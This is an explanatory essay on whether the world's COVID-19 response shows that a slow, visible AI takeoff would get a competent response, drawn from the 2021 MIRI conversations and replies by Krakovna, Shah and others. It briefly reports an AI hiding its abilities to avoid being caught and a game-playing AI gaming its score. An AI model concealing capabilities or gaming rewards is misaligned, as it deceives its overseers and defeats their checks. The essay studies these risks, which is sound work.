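# COVID-19 and whether a slow, visible AI takeoff would get a competent response

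## The 2021 debate and the question it raised

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have disagreed for years about how much warning the world will get. They are mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. They call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people the "takeoff". Governments and companies could watch the danger grow and respond to it if the takeoff lasted years, but if it lasted days they would have only what they had prepared beforehand.

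In the autumn of 2021, a group of these researchers argued about takeoff in a series of online chats. COVID-19, then in its second year, came up as evidence because it was another danger that had grown in plain sight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, took the world's handling of the pandemic as a sign that visible danger does not bring competent action. Others in the debate responded to different parts of his argument. The disagreement matters because much of the optimism about AI rests on the idea that people will deal with the problem once they can see it.

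### Slow and fast takeoff

Yudkowsky had already debated takeoff speed with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years.

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, defined takeoff speed by how long it would take to get from the first near-human-level AI to one that far exceeds people in almost every area. They counted months, weeks or days as fast, and years or decades as slow. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can say exactly when an AI becomes "near human level".

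Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, got round the difficulty by looking at the economy instead. Under the test that Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, set out, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He used output as a barometer for other effects of AI, military ones included. An economy that doubles in T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

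| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose world output starts at 100. In a takeoff that only just passes the test, output rises to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years before doubling to 400 in a single year. In a fast takeoff, it might rise to 103, 106 and 109, then jump to 218 in the fourth year. Output also more than doubles over those four years, but the word "complete" in the test excludes this case because nearly all of the growth came in the last year.

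Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards, because the world economy has never grown at anything like 19% a year. Christiano emphasized this, writing that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky thought this phrasing was disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from today.

In a fast takeoff, as its proponents picture it, AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming power in days to months. A takeoff lasting eighteen months would fit neither this definition nor Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but it would still give governments more time than they had between the first reports of COVID-19 and the first lockdowns.

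Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the real thing, and a slightly worse AGI would already transform the economy. He guessed that AI able to drive growth of 50% a year would arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI able to drive 100%. He is the best-known gradualist, as people who expect a slow takeoff are called, but he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

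One consequence he drew was that strange things would already be happening when the most powerful systems arrived. He added in brackets that "probably everyone is already freaking out". He published this on 24 February 2018, almost two years before anyone had heard of COVID-19. The remark was an aside in an essay about technology and growth, and he did not say what those frightened people would do.

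### Why the speed matters

Four years earlier, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had gone further, giving three reasons to think a slow takeoff was more likely to end well. Safety researchers could study something close to the systems they were worried about, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would spread through society, perhaps until support for safety work matched or exceeded support for work on climate change, and this would bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. AGI would also be more likely to end up in many hands. They were not sure this was good overall, but thought it would probably keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term and make any single failure matter less.

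The pandemic is relevant mainly to the hope that concern about AI will spread and bring help. Researchers can learn from experimenting on a nearly human-level AI even if governments ignore the problem. But the hundredfold increase in effort depends on the public and governments, as does most of what people hope for from policy.

Beliefs about that response also affect what people should work on now. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised pushing towards a slow takeoff wherever possible, but aiming present-day research at a fast one, because so little other work would get done in that case. This advice makes sense if a slow takeoff would attract a lot of help. If it attracted little help, or a lot of misdirected effort, the slow case would also need early work, and pushing towards it would be less useful.

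In a fast takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, whoever builds the first AGI controls what happens, and conventional wisdom may still put the technology thirty years off. In a slow takeoff, there is time to test weaker systems and bring governments on board, but nobody is in charge, and ordinary political and economic competition among governments and large companies determines the outcome. Institutions therefore have time to act in a slow takeoff, but more also depends on how well they act.

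### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2021 MIRI set up channels on the chat service Discord for him and his colleagues to talk with researchers from other groups, most of whom were less pessimistic than he was. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, moderated. The first discussion, on 5 September, was between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced himself by saying he thought alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult". Ngo said he was uncertain how hard it would turn out to be.

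Most of what matters for the pandemic argument happened on 14 September. Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again that day, partly about whether governments would cope with AI. Ngo had also asked for a response to Christiano's essay, which was then three and a half years old. According to the timestamps in the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, Yudkowsky began commenting on it section by section late in the afternoon. He brought up COVID in reply to the essay's line about everyone freaking out. Christiano did not join until after ten that night, and he then wanted to talk about forecasts and bets.

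Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn and others joined over the following weeks. According to MIRI's index of the series, a discussion of Ngo's more hopeful view took place on 25 September, and Christiano and Yudkowsky were still talking in late November. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, talked with Yudkowsky from 6 to 14 November.

The first transcript was published the next day, 15 November, according to GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. MIRI (2021) put the "Takeoff Speeds" exchange on its blog a week later. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), followed on 2 March.

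These are lightly edited chat logs, in which people exaggerate, joke and lose patience. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not written his comments on Christiano's essay calmly, and that he was tired and had lost a lot of hope. In a preface to the first transcript, he asked readers not to describe anything he said there as his "main" argument, because what he stressed depended on where the other person was stuck. The same caution applies to his COVID comment, which was a reply to one sentence. His case for expecting disaster does not depend on it.

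He himself expected ordinary life and ordinary economic growth until a sudden end. In the comments under the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, he called this "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". He did not rule out impressive AI products before then, and said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal ten years later and AGI had still not arrived.

### Four claims

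The hope that people attach to a slow takeoff is several hopes in a row. Taken apart, it comes to this:

1. There will be a period in which AI is visibly powerful but still survivable.
2. People will be alarmed.
3. Their alarm will lead to action.
4. The action will be competent.

Nobody in the chats set out the argument in quite this form, and a gradualist need not accept all of it. Christiano's test concerns only the first claim, and his aside about people freaking out adds the second. Each claim assumes the earlier ones, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41%. The other 59% includes outcomes where catastrophe is still avoided, since alignment may turn out to be easy, or developers may solve it without much outside pressure. Participants in the wider debate used the pandemic as evidence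 about all four claims, and Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, had already compared it with a slow takeoff in a 2020 post.

AI could become visibly powerful without ever passing Christiano's test, because laws and slow adoption might keep it out of so much of the economy that output stayed on trend. Yudkowsky expected something like this. In his exchange with Christiano, he gave vaccines as one example, saying that designing one already took only a day and the rest of the wait was bureaucracy. That is an argument against a four-year doubling, but people might still notice a great deal of what AI could do while growth stayed at 3%. Another of his suggestions is more damaging to the first claim. An AI that understood its situation might hide its abilities for as long as being caught would be bad for it, and the survivable period would then pass without anyone seeing the abilities that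 mattered.

Alarm is vaguer than Christiano's phrase suggests. When he and Yudkowsky tried to agree that night on what "crazy" would look like, Christiano talked about hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on automating AI research. Yudkowsky imagined many people nervously wondering in private whether he had been right, while nobody could say so in public. Both would be signs that something unusual was happening, but private unease would not put it on a government's agenda.

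Alarm also need not grow in proportion to the danger. Many people who worry about AI hope that a warning shot will prompt action, meaning an incident serious enough to frighten people but not so bad that it is too late to act. Yudkowsky compared this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. If somebody had flown a small plane into a building beforehand and killed a hundred people, he did not think the world would have reacted with a scaled-down version of its response to the actual attacks. If he is right, a run of small AI incidents could pass without much response, and the first to get a large response might be too big to survive.

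Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the least attention to how alarm would lead to action. They found it "easy to imagine" widespread support once people saw the issue as imminent, and went straight from there to much more safety work. Climate change is an awkward model for this, because emissions kept rising through decades of widespread concern. Yudkowsky allowed that the people running a dangerous AI system might take fright and stop, but he expected somebody else to carry on. If he is right, alarm inside one company is of little use unless it spreads to the company's competitors or to a government able to restrain them.

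A competent response has to come in time, address the actual source of danger and be large enough to matter. A government could respond to public fear of AI by quickly passing a popular law about chatbots in schools, without affecting any AGI project. According to MIRI's summary of the 14 September conversation, Yudkowsky predicted that governments would not prepare for AI's effects, coordinate around them or otherwise engage with them competently.

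Ngo thought governments might meet the standard. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, reconstructs his reasoning from the discussion of 25 September. Gradual progress would produce cases of misbehaving AI convincing enough to persuade governments. The United States and China could then keep any other country from taking the lead. This would require about as much competence as banning chemical and biological weapons did, and he believed governments were that competent. The comparison is useful because governments have actually banned these weapons, though imperfectly. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

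## Yudkowsky's argument from the pandemic, and the replies

On 14 September Yudkowsky drew two separate points from the pandemic, and a good reply to one often doesn't answer the other. The first was that governments fail to do the useful thing even when they are frightened, which casts doubt on the hope that alarm would lead to competent action. The second was that regulation holds back useful technology so much that AI might change very little before AGI arrives, which would give people little to be alarmed about.

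### Frightened governments

In the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, Yudkowsky allowed that the world was, in a sense, freaking out about COVID. But he complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical tests, was carrying on at a "leisurely pace", and that nobody was scrambling to build more vaccine factories now that rich countries mostly had their vaccines. He had a point, since the FDA had given Pfizer's vaccine full approval only three weeks earlier, more than eight months after allowing its emergency use, and only about 2% of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

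Yudkowsky wrote that the things an effective altruist (someone in the movement that tries to do good by careful calculation) would do at once about COVID were "not even on the table for discussion when politicians meet". He suspected gradualists of daydreaming that something big would happen, prove them right and make all their favourite policies achievable. He added that he was commenting on this habit of mind, which he saw throughout Christiano's essay, and not on whether takeoff would be fast or slow. The COVID remark is therefore not evidence for a fast takeoff, though if the remark is right, a slow takeoff is less comforting.

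A few hours earlier, Yudkowsky had argued the point at more length with Ngo, for about twenty minutes. Ngo wanted readers to know how Yudkowsky expected governments to respond to AI. Yudkowsky was reluctant to answer and asked why anyone would expect him to know. He said he was just sceptical of people who imagined helpful reactions from an "alternate nicer political universe" that had handled COVID quite differently.

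Yudkowsky thought the best anyone could hope for was something like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union on avoiding nuclear war. The two governments installed a direct line between their leaders and tried to keep their provocations from leading to a full nuclear exchange. He took this as an upper bound because governments had managed it within the last hundred years. He doubted that they could set up such a line today if it did not already exist, and called it "lost social technology from a lost golden age".

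Yudkowsky guessed that governments would do nothing in advance. At first he was unsure whether the probability of this was above 50%, but he was sure that no equally simple alternative was nearly as likely. When he narrowed the question to a single government, such as the American or the British, he thought it more than 50% likely that it would prepare for AGI no better than it had for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007.

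In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had some of the higher death rates among rich countries in 2020. On this evidence, a government would not prove Yudkowsky wrong just by having an AI strategy and a high score on an index of AI readiness.

Yudkowsky said nobody could have predicted exactly that the American response to a major pandemic would include the FDA banning hospitals from doing their own COVID tests. The best rule he had found for forecasting how a government would react was to expect a "flabbergasting level of incompetence", with the government doing the wrong thing "in some unpredictable specific way".

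The testing story is true in outline. On 4 February 2020 the US health secretary issued an emergency declaration covering tests for the new virus, and the FDA authorised a test made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Hospital and university laboratories now also needed emergency authorisation to use their own tests, which they would not normally have required. Within days, state laboratories found that the CDC's kits had a faulty component, which could give a signal in samples containing no virus. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories use tests they had validated themselves while it considered their applications.

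"Ban" is a little strong for a requirement to get permission, but for 25 days it had much the same effect. If infections double every three days, that allows about eight doublings, or a roughly 300-fold increase. Two details fit Yudkowsky's rule less well. The requirement came from existing emergency procedures, so a specialist might have predicted it. The FDA also reversed itself in under four weeks, which was far too slow against a virus but might be tolerable in a takeoff lasting years.

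Ngo offered a different lesson from the same events, that governments will make enormous sacrifices to restrict a new technology that carries even a small risk of great harm. This would be good news for anyone worried about AI. Yudkowsky called it "absurdly, absurdly optimistic" and said Ngo was taking a massive failure and looking for the one abstract description that made it sound as if exactly the right thing would happen next time. Ngo replied that he had raised it to point out that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretations, and that it was not his main prediction.

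Yudkowsky then argued that the description did not fit. The FDA was guarding against a few bad results from the hospitals' well-established tests, while the official kits were giving bad results and the shortage of tests was about to do far more damage. He added that governments that really feared risky technology would have agreed to a global ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities).

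Ngo's best answer was lockdowns. He asked what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would impose lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky replied, "Well, I didn't!" He had not realised lockdowns were an option and had expected the virus to spread unchecked. He still thought the general lesson held, because what politicians do is much worse than what people imagine when they picture politicians handling something well.

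This was a bigger concession than he made it sound. By early April 2020, alarm had led governments to ask or order about half the world's population to stay at home. People still dispute whether lockdowns did more good than harm, but they were drastic, fast, hugely expensive and aimed at the actual danger. Someone relying on Yudkowsky's rule in January would not have predicted them.

A reader complained in the comments that Ngo had never really answered the charge of wishful abstraction. Ngo replied by pointing to nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering, which are potentially valuable technologies that face strong opposition. He claimed only that wariness of new technology was also part of the COVID story, and that anyone who thought it would not matter for AI had to argue the point. He did not expect people to oppose technologies rationally, or to oppose the most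 dangerous ones. His claim survives Yudkowsky's objections, but it is less comforting than the original lesson, because indiscriminate wariness might lead people to oppose a medical chatbot and overlook an AGI project.

By 25 September, in notes for their next discussion, Ngo had ranked past efforts by how much competent power governments had applied. He put COVID above the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and below nuclear non-proliferation, the Apollo programme and the world wars. He thought it likely that governments and wider society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID. But when he compared this with what the policies he had in mind would require, he decided he had been too optimistic about governance at the start of the debate. Yudkowsky thought he was still too optimistic. He said that keeping every country except the US and China out of the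 lead in AI would take an effort closer to the First World War, because AI is profitable and people do not loathe it as they loathe poison gas.

Yudkowsky's rule is hard to test because a critic can find some strange mistake in almost any large government programme. If the rule means only that governments will blunder in ways nobody foresaw, it is nearly always true and compatible with their succeeding overall. A government that did something useful, early and on a large scale would count against the stronger claim that most of what governments do will be the wrong thing. The American programme to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked comes close to being an example.

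Nuclear weapons are another possible precedent. Ngo and Yudkowsky later discussed an imaginary Yudkowsky of the 1930s who predicts that, thirty years after the first bomb, anyone will be able to build one in the back yard and governments will not be competent enough to prevent it. Ngo suggested that this man would have called an accurate forecast "insanely optimistic". The real Yudkowsky answered "Mmmmmmaybe", and granted that nuclear weapons had gone "really surprisingly well". He attributed this to the technology, saying that nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war, many countries cannot mine uranium, and a bomb does not produce more and more wealth until, at some unknown setting, it destroys the world. He said his pessimism about AGI carried over to very few other things. That position is reasonable, but it rests on the nature of AI, and COVID adds little to it.

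Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-run risks, suggested in the same conversation that a failure over AI might involve countries signing an unenforced statement of safety principles, much as they had signed the biological weapons convention, and building AGI anyway. Yudkowsky found this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE". Shulman's forecast is more useful than Yudkowsky's rule because people can check it.

Christiano never really addressed the point about competence. His comments on government that night were about whether regulation would hold back growth. Ngo responded to the claim that frightened governments do the wrong thing.

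### Useful AI that nobody may sell

Ngo had also asked whether governments would still be so limited after AI had packed a century of change into a decade and made people ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect any such decade. He said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars went on sale, which he later softened to a very tentative guess. (Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix, and has since expanded to several other cities.)

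Yudkowsky expected early AI to affect the economy mainly where it found a way round regulation. He argued that an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change nothing, because the vaccine would still need FDA approval. Builders could already manufacture houses cheaply, he said, but the construction industry had lobbied for rules that stopped them. He could even imagine output falling by 5% because language models had learned to file lawsuits and environmental objections automatically. A hostile AGI would ignore such rules, so he expected its effects to come all at once.

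He was right about how fast the design went. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on theirs on 13 January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. It was an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for making a viral protein. They could move so quickly because government-funded scientists had spent years working on vaccines against a related coronavirus. The FDA authorised the result 340 days later:

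| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, until Moderna applied for authorisation | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Only the last 18 days were bureaucracy in the everyday sense. Yudkowsky could fairly count the trials as well, since regulators required them, but people also learned from the large trial that the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. Another mRNA vaccine, from the German company CureVac, prevented about 48%. Yudkowsky also spoke of a "multi-year period" before a company may sell a vaccine, which is normal, but this one took less than a year.

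Money explains much of the difference. Under Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May 2020, the US government paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running, and ordered hundreds of millions before anyone knew whether they worked. It risked wasting some factories on a failed vaccine to get a successful one months sooner. Delivery went less well. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about three million had received a first dose by then.

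Yudkowsky applied a higher standard, that of dath ilan, an imaginary society from his fiction. There, somebody would have calculated long beforehand that fast vaccines would be very profitable in a pandemic. mRNA factories would already be built, ready to start as soon as prediction markets, where people bet on future events, signalled an outbreak. Operation Warp Speed was an improvised version of this, four months late. He used the comparison against investors as well as governments. Christiano's gradual build-up to AGI assumes that people promptly notice and fund each profitable step towards it. Investors who failed to build vaccine factories could also overlook the line of research that leads to AGI, and one company might then get far ahead.

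He made a similar complaint about financial markets in the 20 September conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, saying that option prices should have reflected COVID sooner. Stock prices did react late. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at an all-time high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, then lost a third of its value in under five weeks.

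On regulation, Christiano answered that some places might refuse to let anyone build things, but that this was "kind of improbable as a prediction for the whole world". He also thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries, because factories, solar panels, robots, chips and data centres all had room to grow. The next week, he said that nobody's account of takeoff has housing and healthcare leading the explosive growth. He guessed that computing hardware and software would make up 10–20% of the economy by the time AI took over its own improvement. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added that manufacturing, shipping and chip research were mostly unregulated.

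Yudkowsky replied that countries copy one another's errors. He said the whole developed world rejects open borders and its regulators make the same mistakes with "almost perfect precision". If computing hardware made up 2.5% of world output and its production quadrupled, total output would rise by only 7.5%, but he conceded that such a change would matter to his own picture of takeoff. Investment has since gone into chips and data centres, as Christiano said it would. That boom is easy to see, although world output has come nowhere near doubling in four years.

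*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* records the same dispute, with figures. Shulman counted trillions of dollars of American manufacturing, over a trillion in finance and nearly half a trillion in software, and argued that existing law would allow most of it to be automated. Even in medicine, he said, a licensed doctor could relay a machine's advice and treat more patients.

Yudkowsky answered with a parody. He said that if he had reasoned this way in early 2020, he would have predicted that some country would let companies build mRNA factories long before FDA approval, that Israel or another rich buyer would buy the doses, and that the evidence from those sales would overcome other regulators' resistance. He would also have predicted that the FDA would not obstruct testing under a president who distrusted the agency.

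Shulman pointed out that pharmaceuticals are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that the parody requires regulators to improve on their normal behaviour even more than they did. His own AI forecast assumed they would be as bad as usual, because past growth figures already include the usual rate of "insanity and screwups". He reported losing an even-odds bet that the United States would control the virus under Trump, and winning another that vaccine approval and deployment would be faster than ever before. One reader objected that an influenza vaccine had come faster in 1957, though manufacturers make flu vaccines by adapting existing ones. In 2020, the same government failed badly at controlling the virus and did unusually well on vaccines.

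Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but thought it not nearly severe enough to produce a fast takeoff, though he admitted that he had no strong arguments for this yet. Shah moved a little towards Yudkowsky's view, writing in a note added on 21 September that the point was fair and shifted him somewhat towards a fast takeoff on Christiano's definition. He then noticed that world output would never double in a year if AI killed everyone first. He concluded instead that fewer AI products would be in use by the time frightening systems appeared, and was unsure how much this changed the chance of catastrophe.

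### Strict regulators and dangerous AI

Yudkowsky's arguments about competence and growth seem to rely on different views of government. If regulators can keep useful AI out of hospitals and building sites for years, even when companies could make fortunes from it, they might also keep dangerous AI from being built, which is roughly Ngo's lesson. A smaller mismatch is that Yudkowsky treats government mistakes as unpredictable when he discusses competence, but has every developed country making the same ones when he discusses growth.

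Yudkowsky's answer to the larger problem is that the regulation he complains about applies to selling and using things, while he expects AGI to begin as a research prototype. He told Christiano that the company that builds it could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, which regulators would normally approve a few years after the world had ended. Similarly, nobody needed the FDA's permission to design Moderna's vaccine in January 2020, only to inject people with it. A regulator working the same way would delay an AI doctor for years but have no authority over the experiment that produced AGI.

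Strict regulation would therefore help only if it covered AI development. Rules on sale and use would reduce the visible benefits of AI, and perhaps the alarm about it, but would not restrict the most dangerous work. Ngo's examples differ on this point. Opponents of nuclear power have stopped utilities from building the reactors they fear, whereas rules on genetically modified crops mostly restrict planting and sale, and laboratories still develop new ones.

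## How closely the pandemic resembles a slow takeoff

Victoria Krakovna made the comparison more than a year before Yudkowsky's remarks, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She wrote that people expect a slow takeoff to let institutions learn from earlier cases, act on warning signs and agree in good time that there is a problem. She argued that COVID had offered all three advantages and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them. She labelled the post "fairly speculative", but it is more careful than anything on the subject in the MIRI conversations.

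### Three wasted advantages

Krakovna's earlier case was SARS, a related coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800. Governments learned some useful things from it, but the lessons did not carry over to COVID, partly because people could spread COVID without symptoms. Krakovna also called COVID more virulent, which is wrong in the usual sense, since SARS killed a much larger share of the people it infected. She expected AGI to differ from weaker AI in similar ways, so precautions developed for weaker systems might not work on it.

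Britain's experience supports her, although its planners did take SARS into account. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the country's handling of the pandemic, found in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", namely influenza, and had learned too little from past outbreaks. Planners used SARS as their template for every new disease other than flu. On that basis they expected no more than about 200 deaths in the UK, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* COVID has killed over 200,000 people there. Hallett called the choice of template a significant error, because it led planners to assume that such a disease would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. She also doubted that the government's contingency plans for a SARS-like outbreak had ever existed.

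The planners had learned from SARS that it could be contained. An AI company could make the same mistake if it caught several weak systems misbehaving and concluded that it would catch any system that misbehaved.

Countries that had suffered more from earlier outbreaks had learned more from them. MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the government then changed the law so that laboratories could use unapproved tests in an emergency. It authorised its first COVID test on 4 February 2020, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's faulty test.

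Krakovna pointed out that Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China. They could have stocked up on protective equipment and built up testing, but most did neither. These precautions were cheap, and experts had for years described the danger, which everyone could understand. She thought this was a bad sign for AI, where the danger is harder to picture.

Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, is the closest thing to an official test of this claim, and its findings support it. Hallett called the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". Ministers already knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. Hallett thought that if they had introduced the restrictions of 16 March sooner, the lockdown a week later might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

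Hallett's best-known figure is that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%. In February 2026, the head of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that her summary overstated how certain the modelling was. The modellers had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the figure doesn't reflect the lockdown's timing alone. The regulator did not question Hallett's conclusion that the governments acted late, which doesn't depend on the exact number of deaths.

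The autumn of 2020 is stronger evidence against the four UK governments than the spring. By then they had better data, more testing and months of warning about a second wave, but three of the four were late again. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. All four then went ahead with plans to relax the rules for Christmas while the more contagious Alpha variant spread. They eventually improved. When the Delta variant emerged in March 2021, they delayed reopening so that more people could get vaccinated first, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. But by then the virus had been in the country for over a year and England had been through three national lockdowns, and institutions can learn this way only if they survive their first few failures.

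Krakovna's third parallel was the difficulty of agreeing that the danger is real. People were still calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical, while those who dismissed the danger looked prudent. She expected the same with AI, because critics could keep dismissing each advance as not real AI until AGI arrived. This is rather weak evidence about a takeoff lasting years, because March, though very late for COVID, was only about two months after the first clear warnings.

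She gave better examples in notes she added around the end of 2021. Agreement on masks and airborne spread had taken a long time, and people were still scrubbing surfaces that hardly mattered. The World Health Organization announced in March 2020 that COVID was not airborne, and didn't describe it as airborne on its website until December 2021. Experts disagreed about this physical fact for most of two years, even during an emergency.

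The same notes contain mixed evidence about how governments respond to warnings. Like Yudkowsky, Krakovna complained that gain-of-function research had not been banned, and she added that COVID might have come from a laboratory. (In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending new rules.) But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that accidents with weaker AI would give institutions useful practice, though Soares doubts it.

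In 2020, she did not think a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions became more competent before AGI arrived. She said the upheaval of a slow takeoff might replace bad institutions with better ones, or might produce chaos faster than anyone could build replacements. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that he was pessimistic without any such condition. He argued that everyone already knows politics works badly, so people would have found any easy fixes by now. He also expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, which would give a dangerous AI human allies.

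### Shah's three differences

Rohin Shah agreed that the world could have handled COVID better, but he did not think AI would go the same way. He gave three reasons in his research digest, the Alignment Newsletter, and argued for them at more length in the comments on Krakovna's post.

Shah's first reason was that COVID had brought many new problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks that no country could solve by buying from a neighbour. He expected fewer surprises from AI by the time it mattered, because he thought the reasons systems end up with the wrong aims would already be familiar from weaker systems a couple of years before the point of no return. He was not talking about powerful AI's effects on society, some of which will be new.

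Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, found this very surprising. He asked which missing facts had kept anyone from preparing for COVID, given that some countries seemed to be doing fine with the same information. He thought most of the failures were on straightforward, well-understood problems. Shah accepted this and edited his comment to say that the world had failed at known problems too, so COVID's novelty did not really explain the failure. He said this did not affect his other two reasons.

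Even without Arnold's objection, it is unclear what counts as having met a problem before. Shah gave the example of an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing video game, which went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. If the problem is described narrowly, as a fault in one level of one game, solving it doesn't help with AGI. If it is described broadly, as AI systems sometimes doing things people don't want, anyone who had solved it would have solved alignment. Shah wasn't sure how to decide which description to use, and the British experience with SARS suggests that people may choose a convenient one.

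His second reason was that people would have years to respond to a slow takeoff. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but he thought it would be more than fast enough for a slow takeoff.

This is his strongest point if institutions are late by a fixed number of weeks. When infections double every three days, two months allows twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase. In Christiano's slow takeoff, where output first doubles over four years, two months is one twenty-fourth of a doubling, though AI's abilities might grow much faster than output. But institutions may take longer to respond to slower problems, as they have with climate change. Shah himself noted that AI might never produce a crisis like the one that made governments hurry in March 2020, and that warning signs might lead to action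 on something other than the risk of extinction.

Shah's third reason was that people can prevent misaligned AI from being deployed, whereas with a pandemic they mostly have to limit the damage. Krakovna disagreed, arguing that governments can help prevent pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah replied that this would make pandemics rarer without ending them. He said that if alignment is prevention, the fair comparison is with the world's efforts to prevent pandemics before 2020. He did not know whether those efforts had been inadequate given what people knew.

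Being able to prevent a disaster is an advantage only if somebody acts on it, and governments find prevention hard to fund. Hallett observed that preparation costs money, may be for something that never happens, and competes with the problems a minister faces that week. A politician who funded successful AI safety work would have no visible result to point to.

Shah mentioned another argument without endorsing it. Humanity ultimately kept COVID deaths to a fraction of what they could have been, so anyone who predicts failure on AI solely from past failures should predict a partial failure, with some bad effects but no extinction.

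### Readiness and response

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that COVID was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus was irrelevant to nearly everyone until early 2020 and then it was everywhere, with no gradual build-up. He also expected AI to be much harder to ignore. It took months of careful data analysis to show that COVID was worse than seasonal flu, but he thought the effects of AI would be as visible as those of cars, which anyone can see by going outside. He added that COVID was natural and mainly killed old people, whose deaths he thought the public secretly minded less.

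Ben Pace, also of LessWrong, answered that the world had seen bird flu, swine flu and Ebola in the previous two decades, and that Bill Gates and others had been warning of the danger for years. In his view, COVID would look like a fast takeoff only in a world that had never had an epidemic.

In her reply to Barnett, Krakovna made the most useful distinction in the discussion. She compared the response in 2020 to a "medium" takeoff lasting months, and the world's readiness before 2020 to a slow one. For judging a slow takeoff, then, the lost month of February 2020 matters less than the decades before it. Readiness was also poor, and Hallett found that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency despite its high readiness ranking in 2019.

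Krakovna granted that AI systems get steadily more capable, while epidemics do not get steadily more severe, and counted this difference as a reason for optimism. She was less hopeful about AI's visibility. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she expected some owners to worry more about AGI and others to say that their own robot had never tried to take over the world. Barnett's comparison with cars has the same weakness, because people see cars everywhere but have not learned much from them about what might come after.

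### How far COVID should change anyone's mind

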